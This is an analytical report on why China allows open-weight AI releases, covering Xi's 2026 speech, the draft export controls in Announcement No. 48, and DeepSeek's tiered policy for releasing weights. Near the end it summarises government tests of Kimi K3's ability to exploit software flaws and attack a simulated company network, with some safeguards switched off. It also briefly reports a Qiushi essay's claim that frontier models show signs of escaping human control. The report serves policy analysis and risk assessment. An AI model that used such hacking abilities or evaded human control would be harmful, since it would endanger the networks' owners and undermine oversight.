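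The political benefits are harder to measure, but Chinese officials and state media emphasise them. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries with AI. That month Xinhua called open AI technology the common wealth of humanity and credited DeepSeek and Qwen with making AI cheaper for developing countries. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes open source as part of Beijing's case for its vision of global governance. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin is more explicit about what China might gain. In a passage translated by Cheung and Wang, Zhang argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

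Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter in July. It is less clear whether this adoption gives Beijing lasting influence. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert commentaries, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". But customers who have downloaded the weights can keep using them even if relations with China turn bad, and depend on China only for later models.

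Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons to publish their models, so Beijing may only have had to leave them alone. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who runs its product strategy, said Zhipu learned from R1's success that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li also said Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company.

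Commercial reasons can also lead companies to keep their models closed. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Moonshot technicians said in May 2026 that their researchers favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Cheung and Wang describe a similar split at Alibaba, where management gave more weight to income from the API.

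China could also get many of these benefits without publishing its best models. Scientific American notes that OpenAI and Google both publish some weights but keep their most capable systems private. This is harder for Chinese companies while they trail, because an older version of a model that is already behind would attract fewer users. If they caught up or took the lead, they could hold back their best model and still release an impressive one.

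### Independence from foreign suppliers

Cheung and Wang argue that open weights look like a security risk only if security means control over what models say. Beijing's idea of security also includes sovereignty and economic development. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline and train it further on classified data, without relying on a foreign company that could cut it off.

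Anthropic withdrew international access to its Fable 5 model in June 2026, shortly before Zhipu released GLM-5.2. The withdrawal showed that countries can be cut off from a model, which gave both Beijing and foreign governments a reason to prefer model weights they could keep.

The sovereignty argument is a good reason for wide access to weights inside China, but a much weaker one for publishing them worldwide. A Chinese ministry needs only its own copy, and Zhipu could supply the weights to every ministry and state bank in China under contract without posting them on Hugging Face. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, allowed for such an arrangement in a 2025 article for the People's Daily. According to The Strategist's summary, Tang wrote that the industry should use open and closed source as "two legs", which together would develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security.

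Publishing model weights worldwide lets Chinese developers reach foreign users without depending on American permission. Cheung and Wang point out that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 US rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. The advantage may not last, since by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing banning open models based on their country of origin.

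### Waiting for the Americans to find the danger

Several Chinese experts told Webster that if American models are ahead, Americans should be the first to discover that a new ability is dangerous. Webster thinks this may reassure Chinese officials, who may expect enough warning to block a Chinese release. They may also expect to learn from the American response and continue open releases after requiring specific precautions.

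Official attitudes have changed roughly as this explanation would predict. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. Leaders talk about safety more now that the models are approaching the frontier. Lu leaves open whether their views have sincerely changed or they want to look responsible to foreign audiences, a motive that would also explain the timing.

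The warning time may be short. In the summer of 2026, Webster put the gap at roughly six months, and The Strategist cited estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from a model like Mythos. The gap also varies by skill. On the vulnerability test that GLM-5.3 led, it beat models including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A Chinese model could plausibly be the first to reach a particular dangerous ability, although a single benchmark covers only a narrow skill, and an American and British government analysis had rated top Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking overall.

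Even a long gap would give Beijing incomplete warning. An American company that finds a danger in a closed model can fix or withdraw the model, and outsiders may never learn the details. The closed model also would not show what happens when thousands of strangers can retrain it without its safeguards. By the time an incident made the danger obvious, a Chinese model with the same ability might already be on Hugging Face, and Beijing could not recall it.

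Some analysts therefore expect Beijing's attitude to change as the gap closes. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find models with risks like those of Mythos too dangerous to release, especially in open form. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) also predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile near the frontier. It adds that officials lack reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities. If they draw the line in the wrong place, a dangerous model that passes will spread around the world.

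Webster is less sure that a Chinese Mythos would be enough. China was already very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage, so a better hacking model in American hands would change the kind of threat more than its size. He thinks officials might worry more about criminals and smaller adversaries, and about the damage to China's reputation if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe. He compares this to the recriminations over Covid.

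### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official English text). The Wall Street Journal and others took this as an endorsement of open models.

Xi did not mention weights or say that companies should publish their strongest models. According to The Strategist, the Chinese phrase behind "open source, openness" is a slogan that dates from 2017, before large language models existed, and has also covered data sets, cloud computing and research. Xinhua used it in March 2026 for the design of AI chips. In a statement, the conference chair praised open-source ecosystems but also told governments to respect companies' independent choices on matters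 such as intellectual property.

The call for openness is only the first of four points in Xi's speech. The second is that AI must be "secure and controllable", so Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he again called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Webster connects this pairing of openness and security to Xi's 2014 formula, in which development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The 2023 Measures likewise commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis.

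Chinese AI policy has long used the vague term "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, explains in DigiChina that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The phrase "loss of control" was newer, and Arcesati knows of no earlier speech in which Xi applied it specifically to AI. It probably means AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend. Arcesati doubts that this yet amounts to the concern about superintelligent AI common in Western debates.

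In the same part of the speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint Chinese officials usually direct at American export controls. Beijing could still restrict its own models on security grounds, but critics could then accuse it of doing what it criticises.

Four months later, on 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published a much stronger warning about the dangers. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, such systems might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

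The essay links some present harms to open technology. It says criminals used open-source tools to mass-produce false content and stir up public opinion in several countries, and that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. It attributes automated attacks on city water and power systems in 2026 partly to models becoming easier to use. Qing Yuan does not identify any of these incidents, so readers can't check whether Chinese models played a part.

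The essay still doesn't call for an end to open release. It recommends developing safety tools and sharing them as open source, leaving industry room to experiment, and setting red lines. It also lists open-source sharing among the areas where rivalry between great powers has blocked cooperation. Since the essay is about international governance, the fact that it doesn't discuss Chinese licensing is only weak evidence that the party wants open release to continue. The essay is better evidence that the party's theorists now accept the most serious warnings about AI. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November, so it wasn't an editorial slip.

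### Whether Beijing has decided

Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government embraces open models, gives equal weight to control, and has not worked out how to balance the two. Events before and after the speech mostly support this reading. The Ministry of Commerce had consulted companies about limits before Xi spoke. Companies kept publishing models afterwards, and in October the ministry proposed export controls. Yuyuan Tantian answered the resulting fears of a ban by reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration procedure, which according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) covered the open release of models and their licensing overseas. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not stopping open releases but was making clear that it could.

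Cheung and Wang disagree, and call China's support for open weights a calculated strategy. Their view is supported by consistent official praise for openness, and by how well openness suits a country short of chips. Alibaba may also have responded to political encouragement. It had kept Qwen 3.7 closed, but two days after Xi's speech it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist describes this as probably a response to Xi, though Kimi K3's success that same week is another possible reason.

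The idea that Beijing has not decided is also hard to disprove, because it fits both a new release and a new restriction. It is more useful if limited to future models. Beijing seems to have settled on supporting open release of models at present levels of ability. As of December 2026, it had not decided how to handle much more dangerous models, and Cheung and Wang expect it to adopt tiered release control.

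### What each explanation predicts

Most of the explanations predict that open release will continue for now. They differ on what would bring it to an end.

| Explanation | As models become more capable | What would weaken the case for release |
|---|---|---|
| Platform controls protect the Chinese public | Release continues | A model that defeats those controls on a large scale |
| Few people can run the largest models | The largest stay open, and strong small models become the worry | Cheaper hardware or better small models |
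| Openness brings users, influence and computing power | Release continues while China trails | A Chinese lead, plentiful chips or a need for revenue |
| Weights free Chinese users from foreign suppliers | Access continues inside China, with or without worldwide release | Reliable private distribution at home |
| Americans will meet the dangers first | Release stops or slows near the frontier | A serious incident, or a gap too short to give warning |
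| Beijing has not decided | Either outcome is possible | An incident or a political decision |

Eighteen months of releases can't distinguish between these explanations, because Chinese models improved greatly in that time but mostly stayed behind American ones. The October export proposal is more informative. According to Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), its criteria for restricting a model include very large size and a world top-ten ranking, though it exempts technology already public. If officials relied mainly on the hardware barrier, they would have less reason to single out the models that are hardest to run. The criteria make more sense if officials worry about losing valuable technology or about what the strongest models can do.

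Beijing could restrict some open releases without ending them all. Webster expects officials to curb releases only when security risks they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen might persuade them, but they could instead require developers to remove key information from the training data or train the model to refuse. Even a major incident might lead them to stop only the most advanced releases. Beijing could then continue allowing the release of ordinary models to encourage adoption, and continue ignoring foreigners who remove the political censorship from them.

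## State controls on exporting and publishing the strongest models

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence before publishing the weights of the strongest Chinese models. The ministries promised to grant the licence automatically, so the immediate effect would be small. Scholars and officials had discussed stricter schemes in the preceding months.

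### Tiers and a negative list

Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, proposed three tiers of rules for open-sourcing technology at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. As Cheung and Wang describe the scheme, developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

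Huang Li, whose research is funded by a major state social science grant, wants the government to draw up a negative list of models that developers would be barred from publishing. The list would cover models whose published weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons.

The two schemes would cover different models. A cheap model that is unusually good at designing chips could fall into Chen's upper tiers without appearing on Huang's list. A small model trained on virology papers might have no strategic value but still belong on the list. Huang's vulnerability criterion is hard to apply, though, because any good programming model can find some security flaws. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which led all models on a test of this skill, would clearly qualify, but so would most recent Chinese flagship models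 if the criterion were read literally. The criterion needs an ability threshold, and Cheung and Wang do not report one.

Neither scheme is government policy. The general idea of tiers has wider support among Chinese legal scholars, including Zhou Hui, who led the group that drafted the Model AI Law. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea to ordinary readers.

### Talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu

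Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July that MOFCOM had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the talks began in June and involved the state planning agency. They concerned foreign access to the best Chinese models, including closed ones. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Nothing had been decided at that point, and Gradient Flow did not expect Chinese open models to disappear soon.

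The discussions included ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed, so officials seem to have been considering who abroad should be able to use Chinese models at all, not just open weights. The draft they published in October is narrower and leaves foreigners free to use even the strongest models over the internet.

### Announcement No. 48

In draft Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

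The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Under its rules, as set out in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, nobody may export a prohibited technology, and a company needs a licence to export a restricted one. Unlisted technologies are freely exportable, although the exporter has to register the contract. China separately controls dual-use goods and technology under its Export Control Law. Announcement No. 48 belongs to the catalogue system, which lawyers at Han Kun describe as parallel to the dual-use controls and only partly overlapping with them.

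MOFCOM's spokesperson said the same day that 14 of the 40 technologies would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The spokesperson called the revision routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and promised that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The controls apply to large models when restricted technology leaves China. Foreign customers can therefore keep using a restricted model through an API, a website or an app, because the weights stay on the company's computers. The controls also do not cover small versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad falls under the controls, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud may get an automatic licence.

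The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to open-source AI technology that is not yet public would get an automatic licence or similar help. The spokesperson said the intended result was basically, in rough translation, "declare it and it goes".

### The three thresholds

The annex to the announcement contains the technical criteria. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through it item by item, gives three thresholds for large models. A model is restricted if it meets any one of them:

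- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability has reached the "globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as the world top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Rong applied these criteria to current Chinese models a few days after the draft appeared.

| Model | Parameters | Threshold met | Weights public? |
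|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size and ranking | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes, in an open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes |

Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold by 800 billion parameters and was also in the top ten at release, ranking third. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 400 billion parameters below the threshold but still qualifies because Rong places it in the top ten. Rong concludes that the new rules would barely affect either model because their weights are already public, whereas Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 gets no such exemption.

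A model can be over the size threshold but well under the training threshold. Engineers often estimate the number of training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of tokens in the training data. Many of the largest models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model with 2.5 trillion parameters used 50 billion of them for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, its training would take about 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10^24. That is less than a tenth of the training threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size. A company could stay under the size threshold by building a smaller model that uses more of its parameters for each token, but that model might exceed the training threshold.

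The ranking threshold is the strangest of the three because it depends on what other companies do. A Chinese model in ninth place would stop being restricted if two American companies released better ones, so a developer could in principle wait a few weeks for its model to fall in the rankings. The threshold applies to Chinese models only when they are close to the frontier, so it would matter more if Chinese companies caught up. It does not specify which evaluations are "mainstream", or whether a model that ranks fourth at programming and fifteenth overall would be restricted.

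Agent systems have separate thresholds. According to Rong, a system is restricted if it can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once, or choose among at least 200 outside tools. Each criterion also sets a minimum accuracy or success rate. The planning criterion, for example, requires the system to complete at least 90% of its subtasks. Rong expects these limits to affect the agent software of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. But much of an agent's ability comes from its underlying model. If officials attributed the planning to the model, the agent entry could cover the weights of models with well under 2 trillion parameters.

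### Whether a first publication is already public

Rong is right that the Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro files people can download today are exempt. But the next model of the same kind might not be, because its weights would be private until the company uploads them.

If the catalogue had been in force in July 2026, Moonshot could have launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July without an export licence. On the morning of 27 July, the weights would still have been restricted technology, because the model has more than 2 trillion parameters and nobody outside Moonshot had the file, so it had not entered the public domain. Moonshot would have needed an automatic licence before uploading the weights to Hugging Face. Once the upload was complete, the exemption would have applied, and a Chinese cloud company would not have needed a licence to install the same file in Malaysia.

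The draft's wording suggests that openly releasing a model does not qualify for the exemption for public-domain technology. Moonshot's lawyers might argue that the upload itself puts the technology in the public domain, but the exemption covers technology that has "already" become public. The spokesperson also dealt with open-sourcing separately, as a form of export that qualifies for an automatic licence. That licence would have no purpose if publication were exempt from the start. Token Runner reads the draft the same way.

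MOFCOM's October 2025 notice on rare-earth technology exempted technology already in the public domain, but it also set a penalty for anyone who disclosed controlled, non-public technology to an unspecified audience without permission (商务部, 2025). A company therefore could not avoid the controls by publishing first. The notice was issued under the Export Control Law, so it doesn't govern AI models, and the main text of Announcement No. 48 has no equivalent clause. Still, the notice suggests that the ministry regards a first publication as something it can control.

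The new catalogue is harder to apply when a company updates a model. DeepSeek replaced its April preview of V4-Pro with a new version in August. If that happened under the catalogue, the April weights would be public and the August weights would not, even if the two differed only in their last stage of training. A strict official could ask for a new licence with every update, while a more relaxed one could say that the technology was already public and only the weights had changed. A company that had fully described its methods in a paper could make a similar argument about a new model built with them, since technology can also enter the public domain through papers.

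The ranking threshold is hard to apply when a developer launches a model and publishes its weights on the same day, because there may be no independent ranking at the time of export. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had come out that way under the new rules, DeepSeek could have said that the model had fewer than 2 trillion parameters and was not yet in anyone's top ten. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which gave testers time to rank it.

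### Registration and the first two companies

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect immediately, on 16 October 2026. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register both planned and ongoing exports of listed technologies on a MOFCOM website. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires registration for three kinds of export: transferring ownership of technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and allowing a foreign party to become its owner or controlling party. The ministry can add others by notice. Releasing weights under the MIT licence fits the second kind, because the licence gives people everywhere permission to use them. The registration form is less suited to such a release, because it requires the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export, while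 a developer that posts weights publicly has no particular recipient and charges nothing.

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered anyway, within six days of the rule taking effect. MiniMax confirmed this for some of its models in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October, according to Token Runner. DeepSeek has no such filing, so the evidence for its registration is Yuyuan Tantian's report. Overseas licensing may matter more for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, because MiniMax's M3 licence, like Kimi K3's, restricts large businesses. The Chinese technology site IT168 compares both licences with the looser MIT terms of DeepSeek V4. A foreign host that signs a separate agreement with MiniMax is an identifiable recipient in a known country, paying an agreed price.

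Registration gives officials advance notice of which company intends to publish which model. Until October they had no systematic way of learning this, since the filing required under the content rules concerns public services in China. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not give officials the power to refuse it. News coverage nevertheless made it sound like permission. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, used the word "clear", and ChinaTechNews called it an approval.

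Yuyuan Tantian told companies they could continue commercialisation "as usual", and they appear to have done so. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, while the registration duty was in force.

Token Runner checked MOFCOM's pages on 28 October and found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue. Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December, and the announcement sets no date for one. Until they issue it, a company that wants to publish a very large model has to register but does not need a licence under the new entries.

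### What the entries are meant to prevent

The 23 AI entries serve several purposes, and the table below roughly sorts the main ones. The last column is an inference from the entries' wording and the spokesperson's remarks.

| Technology | Proposed status | Likely main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | Preventing misuse |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted | Preventing misuse |
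| Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited | Protecting data |
| Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service | Restricted | Protecting data |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Protecting state systems |
| Models that meet any of the three thresholds | Restricted | Keeping technology from rivals |
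| Advanced agents | Restricted | Keeping technology from rivals |
| Advanced AI chip design, and clusters of over 10,000 AI processors | Restricted | Keeping technology from rivals |

The entry on malicious code has the clearest explanation. The spokesperson said such technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and could endanger China and humanity as a whole if non-state groups or other malicious actors obtained it. The biomedicine part of the list bans exports of certain technology for handling dangerous microbes, with a similar justification. But none of the AI entries that Token Runner, Rong or Global Times describes concerns a model's ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which is the first item on Huang Li's negative list.

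Chinese law defines two classes of sensitive data, "important data" and the more sensitive "core data." In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the researcher Zhao Qiuyan says that "core large models" are prohibited and "important" ones restricted. These terms refer to the data a model was trained on, not to how powerful it is. A weak model trained on core state data and offered as a service would be prohibited, while Kimi K3 would be restricted because of its size.

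Rong traces much of the draft to Manus, a company that built a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The draft's requirement to register a change to a foreign owner closely fits that case, as does its focus on agents. In Global Times, the trade scholar Cui Fan emphasises the need to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to competition with Washington.

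The restrictions on large models fit commercial and strategic motives better than fear of misuse. For example, a Chinese company with a closed model of 2.5 trillion parameters would need an export licence to install it on the servers of one bank in Riyadh, and the spokesperson did not offer to make that licence automatic. The same company would get an automatic licence to release the weights to everyone. A government mainly worried about misuse would treat the two cases the other way round, because the bank, unlike the public, is known, has signed a contract and can be held to conditions. The current arrangement makes more sense if the government wants to stop private sales of valuable technology and still enjoy the benefits of open release.

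The same oddity affects the vulnerability entry, where misuse probably was the concern. The spokesperson offered easy licensing for open-sourcing AI technology in general, without excluding technology that finds security flaws. Taken literally, this means a developer could get an automatic licence to publish such a system. Officials are unlikely to want that for a system on the level of Claude Mythos, so they may add an exception or stop treating the licence as automatic. The problem doesn't arise for malicious-code technology, which is prohibited and can't be licensed.

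Size is also a poor measure of danger. GLM-5.3 is skilled at finding vulnerabilities but has just over a third of the parameters needed to meet the size threshold. It could still be restricted under the vulnerability entry or for a high ranking.

The draft somewhat resembles Chen Bing's three tiers, since it leaves most technology unrestricted, requires licenses for some and prohibits the rest. But Chen wanted frontier open-source technology to face a security assessment before release, while the ministries put frontier models in the middle tier and then waived most of the controls for open ones. They did not create a top tier specifically for the most capable models.

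### No test of political content

None of the thresholds measures what a model will say about politics. If Kimi K3, as Moonshot published it, were retrained to discuss Tiananmen freely, it would still have 2.8 trillion parameters. The extra training would add a negligible number of operations, and unless it damaged the model's abilities, both versions would get about the same scores on public evaluations. The export draft would therefore treat them alike. The agent thresholds cover steps, tools and success rates, and the entries on data concern what went into a model, regardless of its output.

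MOFCOM chose not to include an entry in the draft prohibiting the export of models that fail China's content tests. It could have justified one on the general grounds listed at the start of the catalogue's 2023 edition, which include national security, the public interest and public morals. The ministry had consulted industry widely and had nearly two years to consider the uncensored versions of R1.

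Such an entry would have little effect anyway, because most of the people who remove the political limits are outside China. Perplexity, for example, exported nothing from China when it made R1 1776.

### Closure or a power in reserve

The draft can be seen as the start of closure, because officials at the summer's talks considered keeping the best future models at home. Its thresholds cover the current flagships of Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Registration gives the ministry advance notice, and the licence requirement lets it refuse permission. Governments often introduce a procedure in a mild form and tighten it later. Rong, who is sympathetic to the policy, describes it as a new stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first. Han Kun's lawyers had noticed closer scrutiny of AI technology transfers since 2025, well before the announcement.

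The other reading, which the Straits Times took in October, is that openness remains the default and Beijing has given itself a way to make exceptions. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), pointed out that in most cases a control is not a ban. The ministry made a particular effort to favour open source, and it dropped the idea of limiting foreigners' access to Chinese services. It also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they cease to be advanced, so today's thresholds could rise as models grow.

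The trade specialist Wendy Cutler, quoted in the same article, saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the truce between Washington and Beijing was. The two governments had recently agreed to cut some tariffs and begin talks on AI. On that reading, Beijing may also want controls that it can tighten or relax in a negotiation. If so, a model's licence could depend on events that have little to do with the model.

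The evidence so far suggests that the ministry is holding this power in reserve. It promised automatic licences for open release, which it would not have done if it were intent on ending open release, and companies have continued to publish models. But this judgement rests on a draft that was only seven weeks old in early December. "Automatic" also describes only how officials intend to use the power, and they could change their practice without changing the thresholds.

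The final catalogue should provide some evidence, particularly if it keeps automatic licensing for open source or attaches conditions such as safety test results. After that, the most useful evidence will be how long licences take. A week's wait would hardly matter to Moonshot, but three months would be half the commonly estimated gap between the best Chinese open models and the best American ones. A company facing that delay might instead sell access through its API, which requires no licence.

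## Testing for catastrophic misuse before weights are published

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for deciding which of its future models are too dangerous to release as open weights. DeepSeek intends to judge its models by the harm they could help someone do, whereas the government's draft export controls, Announcement No. 48, would restrict large models according to their size, training and ranking. The twelve-page policy is a company document, and no state body appears to enforce it.

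### How the policy works

DeepSeek will assess each model for four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks, such as help with designing a weapon;
- harmful manipulation, which 刘 describes as the use of persuasion or deception to influence people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

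The company will assess the weights separately from the hosted service (its website and API). According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for one does not count as approval for the other. A model could therefore be approved as a chatbot with filters but not for release as a download.

The testers ask three questions, set out by 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*: first what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters less for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can change its tendencies with further training.

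DeepSeek has to test model weights without service-side filters before publishing them. 程 lists this testing as a condition of the middle tier, but 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that it applies to every model the company plans to publish.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with a reference set of frontier models, which ChinaTechNews describes as the leading closed models available through an API. The comparison determines the model's tier in each risk area.

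| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier set | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, guardrail-free testing, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
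| L3 | At or above the frontier set | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates how close a release would come to a red line, meaning an outcome the company considers unacceptable. Testers have to judge how likely and severe each harm is and explain how uncertain they are. They also record how much the release would add to the existing risk and how it would contribute to the risk that builds up over many releases.

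DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

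Each published model will come with a model card, a document describing the model and its limits. The card has to confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain the decision to publish.

### A model at L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattack

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores it out of 100 in each area. These scores are invented, since the policy sets no numerical limits. In biology the model scores 52, compared with 60 for the best open-weight model and 75 for the frontier set, so it is L1. In cyberattack it scores 72, compared with 50 for the best open-weight model and 70 for the frontier set, so it is L3. It is L1 in the other two areas.

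The weights are a single set of files, so DeepSeek can't average these results or publish the biology part separately. The L3 result therefore applies to the whole model. The model might look unremarkable on an overall ranking, which is a good reason to set the tiers area by area.

Suppose the testers set the red line for cyberattack at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. They run the model without filters 20 times against a realistic copy of such a network. If its best attempt gets only halfway, they might conclude that there is a safety margin, record it and ask the committee for approval. If it succeeds three times, there is no margin, and DeepSeek's own rules bar it from publishing the weights.

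DeepSeek could still consider offering the model through its API, where it can filter requests and ban customers. It could also try to weaken the model's hacking ability and test it again. If the cyberattack score fell to 65, the model would drop to L2, and DeepSeek could publish it after meeting the L2 conditions.

Moonshot has already released a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. It announced the reduction in October, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported.

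### Kimi K3 and the moving tiers

A government assessment of the earlier Kimi K3 shows how quickly DeepSeek's tiers could change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3 and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In the first of two tests, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

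The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a planted route in. The institutes called the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run.

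K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. For the American models, the testers had to switch off safeguards that are active in the public versions.

By DeepSeek's standards, K3 would have been L2 in cyberattack, since it was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the frontier. DeepSeek's policy does not bind Moonshot, and did not exist at the time. But once Moonshot had published K3, another model would have had to outperform it to be rated L2. On the network test, a DeepSeek model that reached step 14 on average would have been L2 on 26 July and L1 two days later, with no change in its ability to attack a network.

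Relative tiers have a sensible rationale. An attacker gains little from a weaker model if a stronger one is already available to download. If DeepSeek held back a model that rivals had already surpassed, it would put itself at a disadvantage without making anyone much safer.

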